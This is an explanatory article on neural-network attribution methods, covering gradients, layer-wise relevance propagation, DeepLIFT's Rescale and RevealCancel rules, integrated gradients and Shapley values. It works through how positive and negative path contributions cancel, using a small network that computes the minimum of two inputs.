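# How positive and negative signals cancel when attributions are passed backward through a neural network

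## How attributions are passed backward and where signs meet

An attribution method explains one output of a neural network by scoring how much each input contributed to it. If the network labels a photograph "cat", the inputs are pixels and the scores form a heatmap. If it predicts the next word of a text, the inputs are the earlier words. A score can be negative, since an input can count against an output. Many methods compute all the scores in one sweep from the output back to the inputs, adding up positive and negative amounts at each layer. Those amounts can cancel, so an input can get a score of zero even though the output depends on it.

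People use such scores to find faults in models. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, scored the atoms of molecules for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Several atoms in a molecule had identical scores although their neighbours differed. This led the researchers to find a flaw in the architecture, which could not tell apart atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each type.

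### Neurons, gradients and paths

A neuron j takes the activations aᵢ of the neurons before it, multiplies each by a weight wᵢⱼ, and adds the products together with a constant, the bias bⱼ:

zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ

It then applies a nonlinear function to this weighted sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU is "open" at a given input if its z is positive and "closed" if its z is negative. An open ReLU has slope 1 and a closed one has slope 0.

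The gradient of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes this rate for all inputs in one pass from the output back to the inputs. The rate for each neuron is a sum over the neurons it feeds. Each term is the later neuron's rate times the slope of that neuron's nonlinearity times the connecting weight.

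A gradient measures how quickly the output changes with an input, which can differ from how much that input contributed to the output. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a linear model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient for the second investment is about ten times the gradient for the first. But if someone puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first produces 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second produces 10,000. Gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the value of its input, gives exactly these amounts.

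Ancona and colleagues also write the same gradient as a sum over paths. A path runs from an input to the output through one neuron in each layer, and it contributes the product of all the weights and activation slopes along it. The gradient for an input is the sum of these products over every path that starts there. In a ReLU network, a path with a closed ReLU on it contributes zero, and every other path contributes the product of its weights, which may be positive or negative.

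### Measuring against a reference

A gradient describes how a function behaves only near a given input. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-neuron function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) to show why this is a problem for attribution. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at x = 1, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero at x = 2.

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, avoids this by comparing the input with a reference, a neutral input that the user chooses. For handwritten digits they use a blank image, and for DNA the average frequencies of the four letters. Running the reference through the network gives every neuron a reference activation. Write Δt for the difference between a neuron's actual activation and its reference activation. DeepLIFT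 splits Δt into contributions C, one for each neuron xᵢ that feeds it, and requires that

Σᵢ C(xᵢ, t) = Δt

This is summation-to-delta, which other authors call completeness. The multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference in the input that produced it, m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx. It is a gradient over a finite step. For a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight. For a ReLU with one input, the multiplier is the change in the ReLU's value divided by the change in its input.

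Multipliers combine by a chain rule. If x reaches z through hidden neurons y₁, y₂ and so on, then

m(x, z) = Σⱼ m(x, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, z)

Suppose x has multipliers 2 and 1 to two hidden neurons, and these have multipliers 3 and −4 to the output. The multiplier from x to the output is then m = 2·3 + 1·(−4) = 2. If x is 5 above its reference, it contributes 2·5 = 10.

In the function above, when x goes from the reference 0 to the input 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is ½. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the multiplier from x to the function's output is also ½. The contribution of x is therefore 2 · ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the function's output.

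Gradient times input also has a reference, implicitly all zeros, but it can still behave oddly. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10. Just below x = 10, the score of x is 0. Just above, gradient times input assigns slightly more than 10 to x and −10 to the bias, which add up to an output barely above zero. DeepLIFT assigns that small output entirely to x and nothing to the bias.

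Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input and multiplies this average by the input's difference from the reference. The scores add up to the change in the output, and they depend only on the function the network computes.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. To compute it, one switches the inputs from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the output that each input makes at its turn. Computing it exactly takes 2ᵈ evaluations for d inputs, so in practice people approximate it. Shrikumar and colleagues present DeepLIFT as one fast approximation.

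All of these scores depend on the reference. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider the product x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Against the reference (0, 0), integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give each input a score of one half. Against (1, 0), integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, because x₁ has the same value at both points. A score of zero can therefore result from a reference that doesn't match the comparison the user intended.

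### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from a different picture. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output's value as a quantity of "relevance" to hand down through the layers. In their basic rule, neuron j divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what each put into the weighted sum:

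R(i←j) = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

A lower neuron's attribution is then the sum of what it receives from all the neurons it feeds. A share of Rⱼ goes to the bias, so the total passed to the lower neurons can differ from Rⱼ.

If the terms in zⱼ nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares can be very large. With terms of 5 and −4.99, a relevance of 1 becomes 500 for one input and −499 for the other. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small stabiliser ε to the denominator, which absorbs some of the relevance.

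In a ReLU network without stabilisers, the basic rule turns out to be gradient times input under another name. An early preprint on DeepLIFT, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, has the proof. An open ReLU's activation aⱼ equals its weighted sum, bias included, so aⱼ can stand in for the denominator zⱼ. Follow the relevance down two layers, from the output k through j to i:

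(aᵢwᵢⱼ / aⱼ) · (aⱼwⱼₖ / aₖ) · Rₖ

The two aⱼ factors cancel. The output's relevance Rₖ is defined as its activation aₖ, so those cancel too, leaving aᵢwᵢⱼwⱼₖ. Summing this over the active neurons j gives the activation of i times the gradient. An inactive ReLU has zero activation and receives no relevance, just as its zero slope blocks the gradient. The exploding shares are therefore only a numerical problem in such networks, because the small denominators cancel in the exact result.

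Ancona and colleagues extended this to a common form that covers several methods. Each method sums products along paths, and the methods differ in the factor that replaces the slope at a nonlinearity f and in the term that multiplies the result at the input. Here z₀ and x₀ are the reference values, and "Rescale" is the DeepLIFT rule that gives the positive and negative parts of a neuron's input the same multiplier.

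| Method | Factor at each nonlinearity | Multiplied at the input by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | f′(z) | x |
| Basic LRP | f(z) / z | x |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (f(z) − f(z₀)) / (z − z₀) | x − x₀ |
| Integrated gradients | f′(z), with the whole path sum averaged between reference and input | x − x₀ |

### Where the signs meet

Positive and negative contributions first combine in a neuron's weighted sum, before the nonlinearity. If a neuron without a bias receives +5 from one input and −4 from another, the sum is 1 and the ReLU passes it on. If the −4 becomes −6, the sum is −1 and the ReLU outputs 0. The neuron's factor is then 0 under the gradient, basic LRP, and Rescale with a reference of zero, so neither input receives any attribution through this neuron. Each of these methods uses one factor per neuron, which depends only on the sum.

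A closed ReLU produces zero gradients even when the inputs have no opposing signs. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives the example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0), where both gradients are zero but a large enough increase in either input changes the output. The zero gradients mean only that the function is flat near that point, not that the inputs are unimportant.

Positive and negative signals meet again on the way back, wherever several paths from one input come together. In the chain rule example, one path was worth 6 and the other −4, leaving a sum of 2. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) proves that the gradient of a ReLU network is always the difference between a non-negative total for the positive paths and a non-negative total for the negative ones. The subtraction discards the size of both totals, so a gradient of zero may mean that no open path leads from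 the input to the output, or that two very strong paths cancel.

Signs still meet at this second point when a method uses a better factor at the nonlinearity, because every method in the table adds up its paths. Integrated gradients averages many gradients, each of which already sums over the paths. The Shapley value uses only the network's outputs, so it has no paths to add, but it can also average a positive effect under one ordering of the inputs with a negative effect under another.

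### When cancellation is correct and when it misleads

Suppose an input a reaches the output by two paths without any nonlinearity, and one multiplies it by 3 and the other by −3. The output is y = 3a − 3a, which is zero for every value of a, so the score for a should be zero. Sundararajan and colleagues require a score of zero for any input on which the function does not depend. They also require that two networks which compute the same function get the same scores, and this network computes the same function as one with no connection from a. A method that counted only the positive path would give a score of 3a to an input that has no effect on the output. Ancona and colleagues prove that all the methods in the table agree for linear models.

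Methods built from finite steps do not always meet the second requirement. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), which give equal outputs for all inputs. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a reference of zero, DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. The sizes of the positive and negative amounts inside a network therefore depend partly on how it is wired, even when the function is the same, and this is a reason for caution about any method that reports them separately.

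When one of the two paths runs through a ReLU, cancellation can hide the output's dependence on the input. Let y = 3a − 3·ReLU(a). At a = 2 the ReLU is active, so the terms are 6 and −6 and the gradient is 3 − 3 = 0. At a = −1 the ReLU outputs 0, so only the first path contributes and y = −3. The output therefore does depend on a, and the two paths cancel only at inputs where the ReLU is active.

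Even here, zero can be the right attribution for a, depending on the reference. If the reference is 0, zero is right because the output is 0 at both points. If the reference is −1, the output has risen by 3, and only a has changed. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both attribute 3 to a, while gradient times input still attributes 0.

Summation-to-delta corrects the score in this example because a single input has to account for the whole difference in output. With two or more inputs, it fixes only the total of their scores. One input can then receive the entire difference while another scores zero, because the second input's paths cancel while the first input keeps a ReLU active. This happens in a small network that computes the minimum of two numbers, the case for which Shrikumar and colleagues designed their RevealCancel rule. The rule gives the positive and negative parts of a neuron's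 input separate multipliers.

An incorrect score of zero does more harm now that people act on the scores. *Playing the Network Backward* lists recent uses: correcting vision models that rely on spurious cues, identifying the attention heads that a language model uses to retrieve information, and locating the components behind a behaviour by attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping one internal activation. A researcher who works down a ranked list of components is likely to drop those near the bottom without testing them.

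*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) gives evidence that important components can have low gradient scores. In small transformers with 20 components, trained to reverse sequences of numbers, Ye looked for components that ranked far lower by gradient than by the damage caused by removing them. Removing the top two in each model cut accuracy on longer sequences by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 10 for components with the opposite mismatch. A large drop was expected, since Ye selected the components partly for that damage, but the gradient had ranked them low. The scores were the sizes of gradients on the components' weights, and Ye attributes the mismatch to redundancy between components, so the experiment is not evidence that cancelling signs caused the low scores.

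## A two-input network in which signed sums hide a dependency

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a very small network that computes the minimum of two numbers:

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

The network outputs the smaller of its two inputs. If i₁ is larger, the ReLU outputs the excess i₁ − i₂, and subtracting this from i₁ leaves i₂. If i₁ is smaller, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is i₁. When i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 2, with a reference of zero for both, the ReLU receives 3 − 2 = 1 and outputs 1, so the network's output is 3 − 1 = 2.

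### Three methods, one answer

The input i₁ reaches the output along two paths. The direct path has a weight of 1, so it contributes +3. The other path goes through the open ReLU and enters the output with a weight of −1, so it contributes −3. The total for i₁ is 0. The input i₂ reaches the output only through the ReLU. The weights into and out of the ReLU on this path are both −1, so their product is +1 and i₂ contributes +2.

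Gradient times input is exactly this calculation. The gradient is 1 − 1 = 0 for i₁ and 1 for i₂, and multiplying by the inputs gives scores of (0, 2). The ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier under the Rescale rule equals its slope of 1, and the rule gives the same scores.

For integrated gradients, the path from the reference to the input runs through the points (3t, 2t), for t from 0 to 1. At every point after the start, the ReLU receives 3t − 2t = t, which is positive, so the ReLU is open and the gradient is (0, 1). The average gradient is therefore (0, 1), and the scores are again (0, 2). The score for i₁ is zero because i₂ is the smaller input along the whole path. Shrikumar and colleagues explain the result by noting that at any given point the gradient is zero for one of the two inputs, but this doesn't quite explain it, because that input could be i₁ at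 some points and i₂ at others.

A different reference can change this. The minimum is also 0 at (0, 1), but on the path from there, i₁ is the smaller input for the first half and i₂ for the second. Each gradient therefore averages ½, so integrated gradients gives 3 · ½ = 1.5 to i₁ and 1 · ½ = 0.5 to i₂. Rescale gives the same scores because the ReLU's input rises by 2 and its output by 1.

The agreement between the three methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. This network has no biases, so scaling both inputs by a positive factor scales every weighted sum equally, and no ReLU switches on or off between zero and the input. Ancona and colleagues prove that Rescale coincides with gradient times input in any ReLU network without biases if the reference is zero. The scaling argument extends this result to integrated gradients.

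The signals still nearly cancel when the ReLU's sharp corner is replaced by a tight smooth curve, whose slope is never exactly 0 or 1. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that if a network's ReLUs are replaced by softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, its integrated gradients scores approach those of the ReLU network as the softplus sharpens. In the minimum network, replacing the ReLU by ln(1 + e^(βz))/β gives i₁ a score of about 0.21 at β = 10 and 0.02 at β = 100, and the score goes to zero as β grows.

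The zero for i₁ also appears in a network without cancelling paths. The formula i₂ − ReLU(i₂ − i₁) computes the same minimum. At (3, 2), its ReLU receives 2 − 3 = −1 and outputs 0, which blocks the only path from i₁. All three methods still give (0, 2). The opposing signs are combined across two paths in the original network and inside a weighted sum in this one, but the scores are the same because both networks compute the same function. Wherever i₁ is larger than i₂, the minimum equals i₂ and doesn't change with i₁.

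### Removing one input at a time

A more direct way to test an input is to set it to its reference value and run the network again. Setting either i₁ or i₂ to 0 makes the minimum 0, so the output falls by 2. Similarly, three left shoes and two right shoes make two pairs, and taking away all the left shoes or all the right shoes leaves no pairs. Ancona and colleagues call this method Occlusion-1, and its scores here are (2, 2).

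This is consistent with the gradient of zero. Lowering i₁ from 3 to 2.5 leaves the output at 2, and the output falls only once i₁ drops below 2. Removing i₁ is a large enough change to reach that range. But the removal scores sum to 4 although the output is only 2, because the same two pairs count twice, once as the loss from removing the left shoes and once as the loss from removing the right shoes.

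In other networks removal gives scores that are too low. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a network that behaves like a logical OR, in which either input is enough to bring the output to its ceiling. With the ceiling set at 2, where they use 1, it computes

y = 2 − ReLU(2 − i₁ − i₂)

At (3, 2) the ReLU is inactive and the output is 2. Removing either i₁ or i₂ alone leaves the output at 2, so both inputs score 0, even though removing both lowers the output to 0. The gradient is also zero for both inputs. Rescale does better, with scores of 1.2 for i₁ and 0.8 for i₂, because the ReLU's input falls by 5 and its output by 2, which gives a multiplier of 0.4. Integrated gradients gives the same scores. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan noted in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) that the effect of removing a feature can be large or small depending on whether the feature combines with the others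 like an AND or like an OR.

This kind of saturation is common in trained networks. In the same paper, the researchers gradually brightened thirty random photographs from black to their normal brightness while an image classifier scored them. The score for the top class levelled off in all thirty, and in most of them at about a fifth of normal brightness.

Ancona and colleagues compared Occlusion-1, which removes one input at a time, with integrated gradients on a classifier of handwritten digits. They deleted pixels in the order each method ranked them. Following the Occlusion-1 ranking changed the output more at first, but after about 20 deletions the integrated gradients ranking had the larger effect. They conclude that Occlusion-1 is better at describing each input in isolation and integrated gradients is better at describing many inputs together. This conclusion may not hold for every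 network, since in the minimum network integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to an input that the joint effect requires.

### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value gives a third answer. With two inputs there are only two orders in which to switch them from 0 to their actual values:

- i₁ first: the minimum goes from min(0, 0) = 0 to min(3, 0) = 0, and then to min(3, 2) = 2. So i₁ adds 0 and i₂ adds 2.
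- i₂ first: the minimum goes from 0 to min(0, 2) = 0, and then to 2. So i₂ adds 0 and i₁ adds 2.

Averaging the two orders gives (1, 1). The RevealCancel rule also gives (1, 1).

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show how the Shapley value relates to integrated gradients. Suppose we divide each input's change into m equal steps and compute the Shapley value with each step as a separate player. With m = 1, this is the ordinary Shapley value. As m grows, a random ordering of the steps increases both inputs almost evenly, so it stays close to the straight path that integrated gradients uses. For the minimum network at (3, 2), m = 2 gives steps of 1.5 for i₁ and 1 for i₂. Averaging over the six possible orderings gives scores of about 0.83 for i₁ and 1.17 for i₂. With more steps, the scores move towards (0, 2).

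The two methods therefore differ only in the path the inputs take from the reference to their actual values. This fits Sarpong and Commey's view that attribution methods disagree because of their axioms, their notion of an absent feature or their path, not because one method is more sophisticated than another.

### Whether the zero is an error

Shrikumar and colleagues call the result (0, 2) misleading. It gives i₂ full credit for an effect that depends on i₁. In the backward pass, i₂ contributes −2 to the ReLU's output, which becomes +2 at the network's output. But i₂ can lower the ReLU's output only because i₁ has raised it. If i₁ were 0, the ReLU would output 0 for any non-negative i₂, and i₂ would contribute nothing.

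In their paper on integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the minimum of two inputs, 1 and 3. They note that their method credits the whole change to the smaller input, which they call "the critical variable", while the Shapley value credits half to each input. They write that preferring one over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

Sundararajan and Najmi also consider inputs of 5 and 1, and again find neither reading obviously better. They report Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5 for this example, which must be a mistake, because their definition gives 0.5 and 0.5. Raising an input can't lower a minimum, so no ordering of the inputs could produce a negative contribution.

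The same paper also identifies axioms that separate the two methods. Both satisfy a common set, which includes a score of zero for any input the function never uses. Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies this set and proportionality, which requires scores proportional to the inputs when the function depends only on their sum and the reference is zero. The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies the common set and demand monotonicity, which requires that raising an input never lowers its score if raising it never lowers the output.

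Integrated gradients violates demand monotonicity in the minimum network. When i₂ stays at 2 and i₁ rises from 1 to 3, the output rises from 1 to 2 and the Shapley value of i₁ rises from 0.5 to 1, but its integrated gradients score falls from 1 to 0. The scores for the two inputs jump from (1.99, 0) at i₁ = 1.99 to (0, 2) at i₁ = 2.01. Rescale has the same jump, although Shrikumar and colleagues recommend DeepLIFT partly because it avoids the jumps of gradient times input. The jump is reasonable if the scores are meant to identify the limiting input, which changes at that point. It is much harder to defend as a way of sharing credit, since a tiny change in one input moves all the credit to the other.

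Axioms alone can't settle the matter, because people disagree about which ones to accept. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claim that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies its axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer four new sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive and that there is still no consensus on what makes an explanation correct. They drop the requirement that scores add up to the change in output.

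For two inputs between 0 and 1, one version of their method scores an input by holding it fixed and averaging the output over all values of the other. For the minimum function at (0.9, 0.6), which has the same proportions as (3, 2), the scores are 0.495 and 0.42. Both inputs get credit, the larger one gets more, and the total exceeds the output of 0.6.

Integrated gradients still has practical advantages. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 evaluations per explanation, far fewer than an exact Shapley value takes for an image. They also point out that the Shapley value uses inputs that mix reference and real values, such as a photograph with scattered black pixels. A trained network may never have seen anything similar, so its output there may be a poor guide to its behavior on normal inputs. Removing one input at a time has the same weakness. The minimum network avoids this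 problem because its output is equally meaningful at (3, 0) and at (3, 2).

The choice may also matter less on average than this example suggests. In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove that the two methods agree exactly for any product of inputs. At (3, 2), for instance, the product is 6 and each input gets 3. A product needs both inputs, as a minimum does, but it keeps responding to each of them along the path, so integrated gradients doesn't miss every joint effect. The researchers also fitted ReLU networks to simulated data from an eight-input function that included products, a maximum and an absolute value, and judged the differences between the two methods "not excessively big". I expect that to hold for many tabular problems, but they didn't measure how often a necessary input scored zero.

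Which scores are appropriate depends on what they are used for. A shoemaker who wants one more pair should make a right shoe, and (0, 2) reflects this because right shoes limit the number of pairs. The same scores would badly mislead someone choosing which shoes to throw away. That person needs to know how much the output depends on each input, which removal measures as (2, 2). If two suppliers provided the left and right shoes and want to split the proceeds, (1, 1) is a reasonable split, since neither delivery was worth anything without the other. A researcher who uses attributions to decide which parts of a network to ignore faces the same kind of choice as the person throwing away shoes, so for that purpose the zero is an error.

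### What one score per input leaves out

The Shapley value doesn't solve the whole problem. The table compares three functions that all output 2 at (3, 2), with a reference of zero. Each pair in the table gives the scores for i₁ and i₂.

| Function | Removal | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(i₁, i₂), which needs both inputs | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| i₁/3 + i₂/2, where the inputs act separately | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
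| min(2, i₁ + i₂), where either input is enough | (0, 0) | (1.2, 0.8) | (1, 1) |

The Shapley scores are identical in all three rows, so they don't show whether the inputs work together, separately or as substitutes. Integrated gradients gives different scores in each row, but it would also give the minimum's scores, (0, 2), to a function that returned only i₂. The methods must agree in the middle row because the model is linear and the reference is zero. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) proves that removal and integrated gradients both give exact Shapley values in that case.

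The missing information is the interaction between the inputs. One way to measure it is to take the effect of switching on both inputs and subtract the effects of switching on each alone. For the minimum, this is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2, so the whole output comes from the interaction. For the sum it is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, and for the OR-like function it is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) treats attribution methods as different rules for dividing such effects among the inputs, which explains the numbers above. The Shapley value gives each input its own effect plus half of the interaction. Removal gives each input its own effect plus the whole interaction, so its scores add up to too much for the minimum and too little for the OR-like function. For the minimum, integrated gradients assigns the whole interaction to i₂.

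No better rule for dividing the interaction could get around this. Ancona and colleagues define a property called sensitivity-n: for any n inputs, their scores should add up to the change in output when one removes all n together. In the minimum network, removing i₁ lowers the output by 2, removing i₂ lowers it by 2, and removing both also lowers it by 2. The scores a₁ and a₂ would have to satisfy

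a₁ = 2,  a₂ = 2,  a₁ + a₂ = 2

which is impossible. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they study satisfy the property for every n only when the model behaves linearly. With one number per input, they explain, there are "not enough degrees of freedom" to capture nonlinear interactions. Sundararajan and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their work on integrated gradients doesn't address interactions between inputs.

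The alternative is to score combinations of inputs. *Explaining Explanations* describes a method by Tsang and colleagues (2020) that detects interacting pairs, merges them into groups that don't interact with one another, and scores each group. In the minimum network, i₁ and i₂ would form one group with a score of 2. The OR-like function would also have one group with a score of 2, so distinguishing the two functions still requires the sign of the interaction. Scoring every pair also takes a lot of computation, since a 224 by 224 image has about 50,000 pixels but more than a billion pairs. Some effects also need three or more inputs at once.

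## The RevealCancel rule and its limits

The RevealCancel rule gives each input of the minimum network a score of 1, as the Shapley value does, but needs only one backward pass. At each neuron, it separates the inputs that push the neuron up from those that push it down, then computes each group's effect with and without the other. This requires some extra bookkeeping in DeepLIFT.

### Two parts for every difference

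Shrikumar and colleagues split each neuron's difference from its reference into a positive and a negative part:

Δx = Δx⁺ + Δx⁻

A network input lies either above or below its reference, so either its positive or its negative part is zero. A hidden neuron can have nonzero positive and negative parts at the same time. If some of its inputs raise it by 5 and others lower it by 2, its parts are +5 and −2 and its difference from its reference is 3.

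The linear rule handles weighted sums, y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. The bias b is the same for the reference and the actual input, so it drops out, and each xᵢ changes y by wᵢΔxᵢ. The rule adds up the positive changes to get Δy⁺ and the negative changes to get Δy⁻. Since xᵢ and y each have two parts, there are four contributions from one to the other:

| | to Δy⁺ | to Δy⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| from Δxᵢ⁺ | wᵢΔxᵢ⁺ if wᵢΔxᵢ > 0, otherwise 0 | wᵢΔxᵢ⁺ if wᵢΔxᵢ < 0, otherwise 0 |
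| from Δxᵢ⁻ | wᵢΔxᵢ⁻ if wᵢΔxᵢ > 0, otherwise 0 | wᵢΔxᵢ⁻ if wᵢΔxᵢ < 0, otherwise 0 |

The condition in every cell uses the whole difference Δxᵢ, so both parts of xᵢ always go to the same side of y. Most of the rule's limits follow from this. For the neuron with parts +5 and −2 and a weight of 2, the net effect on y is 2 · 3 = 6, which is positive, so Δy⁺ receives both +10 and −4. The positive part of y now contains a negative contribution, and the information that the 6 came from opposing signals is lost.

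A neuron can also have a difference of exactly zero when its positive and negative parts are large, such as +3 and −3. Neither condition in the table then holds, so all four contributions would be zero and no attribution would pass back through the neuron. To prevent this, Shrikumar and colleagues give both parts of xᵢ a multiplier of 0.5wᵢ to Δy⁺ and 0.5wᵢ to Δy⁻.

Suppose the weight is 2, and the positive and negative parts of y have multipliers of 2/3 and 1/2 to the output. The multiplier for both parts of x is then 0.5 · 2 · (2/3 + 1/2) = 7/6. The inputs that raised x by 3 share a score of 3.5, and the inputs that lowered it share −3.5. These scores show the opposing signals behind x while still adding up to zero, as summation-to-delta requires. The value 7/6 is also a natural choice because it is the midpoint between the multiplier for a slightly positive difference in x, 2 · 2/3 = 4/3,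 and the multiplier for a slightly negative one, 2 · 1/2 = 1.

### One multiplier or two

The linear rule only sorts contributions. The two DeepLIFT rules differ in what they do at the nonlinearity y = f(x).

The Rescale rule applies its single multiplier, Δy/Δx, to both parts of x. In the minimum network at (3, 2), where this multiplier is 1, the ReLU receives parts of +3 and −2 and outputs the same parts. When Δx is close to zero, Shrikumar and colleagues use the gradient instead, since dividing by a tiny number is unstable.

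RevealCancel computes a separate change for each part. With x⁰ for the reference value of x,

Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

and the multipliers are m⁺ = Δy⁺/Δx⁺ and m⁻ = Δy⁻/Δx⁻.

These are the Shapley values of a game with two players, the positive part and the negative part, which can be added in either order. In each formula, the first bracket is the effect of adding that part first, and the second bracket is the effect of adding it after the other part. The two formulas sum to f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰), the total change in f.

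In the minimum network at (3, 2), i₁ raises the ReLU's input by 3 and i₂ lowers it by 2:

- Δy⁺ = ½[ReLU(3) − ReLU(0)] + ½[ReLU(1) − ReLU(−2)] = ½ · 3 + ½ · 1 = 2
- Δy⁻ = ½[ReLU(−2) − ReLU(0)] + ½[ReLU(1) − ReLU(3)] = ½ · 0 + ½ · (−2) = −1

The ReLU enters the output with a weight of −1, so i₁ gets 3 from its direct path and −2 through the ReLU, for a total of 1, and i₂ also gets 1. Shrikumar and colleagues show that, in general, each input receives half of the minimum.

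For any ReLU with no bias and a reference of zero, the multipliers can be written in terms of P, the size of the positive part of its input, and N, the size of the negative part.

| State of the ReLU | RevealCancel, positive part | RevealCancel, negative part | Rescale, both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open (P > N) | 1 − N/(2P) | ½ | 1 |
| Closed (P < N) | ½ | P/(2N) | 0 |

When P and N are nearly equal, all four RevealCancel multipliers are close to ½, whereas the Rescale multiplier jumps from 1 to 0 when the ReLU turns off. The minimum network's scores therefore no longer switch from one input to the other when i₁ passes i₂.

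RevealCancel also gives (1, 1) when the minimum is written as i₂ − ReLU(i₂ − i₁). At (3, 2), the ReLU receives +2 from i₂ and −3 from i₁ and outputs zero, which RevealCancel splits into +1 for i₂ and −1 for i₁. Subtracting these from the direct path's scores, 2 for i₂ and 0 for i₁, gives 1 for each input. Because the ReLU's output difference is zero, this result depends on the half-weight convention. Without it, the scores would be (0, 2).

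### How close it comes to the Shapley value

RevealCancel computes exact Shapley values for two groups of inputs at one neuron, then divides each group's credit among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. According to Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Rescale explains the nonlinearity exactly, as a function of one variable, and then passes the result back through the weighted sum as if everything were linear. RevealCancel explains the nonlinearity together with the division into two groups before passing the result back linearly.

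RevealCancel improves on Rescale only where a neuron receives both positive and negative signals. In the OR-like network y = 2 − ReLU(2 − i₁ − i₂), both inputs lower the ReLU's input, so RevealCancel groups them together and gives them the same unequal scores as Rescale, whereas their Shapley values are equal.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) generalises this to any number of groups. Rescale uses one group and RevealCancel uses two. More groups would bring the scores closer to the neuron's exact Shapley values, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

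Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, work out what this grouping does to interactions. They write the function as a Taylor series, a sum of products of its inputs, and track who gets credit for each product. Under RevealCancel, the positive and negative groups each get half of any product that involves both, and the rule then divides each half as integrated gradients would. Take the product x₁x₂x₃², where x₁ and x₃ push the neuron up and x₂ pushes it down:

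| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| RevealCancel | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Deng and colleagues say that RevealCancel's division is closer to the Shapley value than Rescale's, but that isn't true of every term. Here, x₂ gets half of the product because it is alone in its group, which is further from a third than its share under integrated gradients. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* has a similar theorem for the rule.

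Some numerical evidence suggests that RevealCancel approximates Shapley values better than Rescale does on average. In their 2019 paper, Chen and colleagues compared several rules with the exact Shapley values for a single neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100), using a reference of zero and 100 inputs with values drawn between −1,000 and 1,000. Their own variant, RevealCancel-Mean, was much more accurate than Rescale but only modestly more accurate than the original RevealCancel, so the original must also have been much more accurate than Rescale. The experiment used only one neuron, so it can't show what happens when errors pass through several layers.

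### Attributions from silent neurons

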